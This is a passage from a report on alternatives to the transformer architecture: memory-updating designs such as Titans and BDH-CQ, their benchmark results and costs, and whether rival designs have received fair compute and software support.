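The delta rule can also be interpreted as gradient descent on the memory's error. If that error is half the squared distance between S·k and v, one step with step size β gives exactly the update above. In this narrow sense, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 already learn as they process input, although the memory normally lasts only until the session ends and the parameters never change.

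Titans, which Behrouz and colleagues at Google introduced around the start of 2025, uses a small neural network as its memory. The network's weights change as the model reads, and change more when a token is surprising. Hope, a later design from the same group, adds several memories that update at different speeds, so some can retain older material. The published tests used models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, too small to show whether either design would help a leading model.

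BDH-CQ, from the startup Pathway, combines a changing memory with looping. It reads a puzzle's example pairs one at a time, updating its memory, then loops over the new grid without writing anything. Unlike HRM, it was trained without identification numbers or the test puzzles' examples. With 150 million parameters, it solved 29.5% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at $0.0007 each. GPT-5.6 Luna at its lowest setting scored 34.2% at about 11 times the cost per puzzle, after a cut in Luna's price.

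Engdahl and colleagues also tested how far the model could extend a rule. After seeing examples with two to four bars, it sorted up to five bars by height almost perfectly. It got 29 of 36 right with six bars, but only 1 of 24 with eight. In a rerun with eight bars, adding one eight-bar example raised the score from 0 to 13 of 24. The model does learn from the examples, but its memory lasts for only one puzzle, and it was trained on similar puzzles. Pathway keeps the exact update rules secret, and the outside auditors who confirmed the main score are also co-authors of the paper.

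None of these systems yet learns for months without forgetting, which is what their supporters most want. Jerry Tworek, who worked on reinforcement learning at OpenAI, and Rohan Anil, who helped to lead pretraining for Gemini, founded Core Automation to work on this problem. 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), a Chinese article about the company, gives Tworek's reasoning. A model can learn from its context, but it loses what it learned when the context is cut or a new session begins. Developers can instead keep updating the parameters, but that takes a lot of data and tends to damage old skills. Tworek therefore wants an architecture that contains its own method of learning. Anil regards written reasoning as a workaround for networks with too few layers.

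In *What Comes After Transformers?* (Lorica, 2026), Pathway's chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, similarly argues that transformers are badly suited to handling time and learning from experience. The founders of both companies have an interest in making this argument, and on EBR-bench a few leading models already improved with practice almost as much as people did.

### Whether the rivals have had a fair chance

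Moonshot AI has now trained a mixed-design rival to the transformer at scale. Its *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the first open model of that size. But K3 still uses attention in a quarter of its layers and writes one token at a time, so it is more a modified transformer than a replacement.

The objection does hold for the other designs. Training the larger Ouro model took roughly 5 × 10²³ operations, counting every loop, which is about a thousandth of Grok 4's total. The smaller amount of compute may explain its lower scores, but nobody has shown that more would close the gap.

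In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) argue that a successful design reduces the supply of ideas for its successors. They analysed 7.2 million computer-science papers and measured how unevenly keywords were distributed, on a scale from 0 (all equally common) to 1. The figure had been steady for decades, then rose from 0.26 in 2017, when the transformer was introduced, to 0.33 in 2025. They also found that 54% of researchers' moves between subfields were into AI.

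This is only indirect evidence about rival architectures. A database specialist who moves into AI to work on state-space models would increase both the concentration that Lu and colleagues measure and the variety of designs. They also find that AI produces more new ideas than other fields. They do not measure computing budgets, which the objection is mainly about. Leading laboratories spend most of their research computation on experiments, so they may have tested looped or continually learning models privately and found them worse, or adopted them without saying so.

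The evidence is firmer that software has held these designs back. It made Mellum's mixed designs too slow and hindered reinforcement learning for Ouro. Neither problem shows how well the designs would work with equal support.

Researchers can compare architectures fairly without a record-size training run. Interconnects calls Olmo Hybrid the best open model for studying mixed designs because it is almost identical to Olmo 3 7B apart from the architecture. Similar pairs at several sizes would show whether an alternative's advantage over the transformer grows or shrinks with scale. AI agents can also do some of the search for better designs. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), 16 agents running on GPT-6 Astra had 80 rounds to improve a linear-attention layer in models of 150 million parameters, and the researchers then scaled the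 best design up to 1.3 billion. The agents could change how the memory worked but had to keep the depth and the feed-forward network, so they were trying to improve one component of an existing kind of model.
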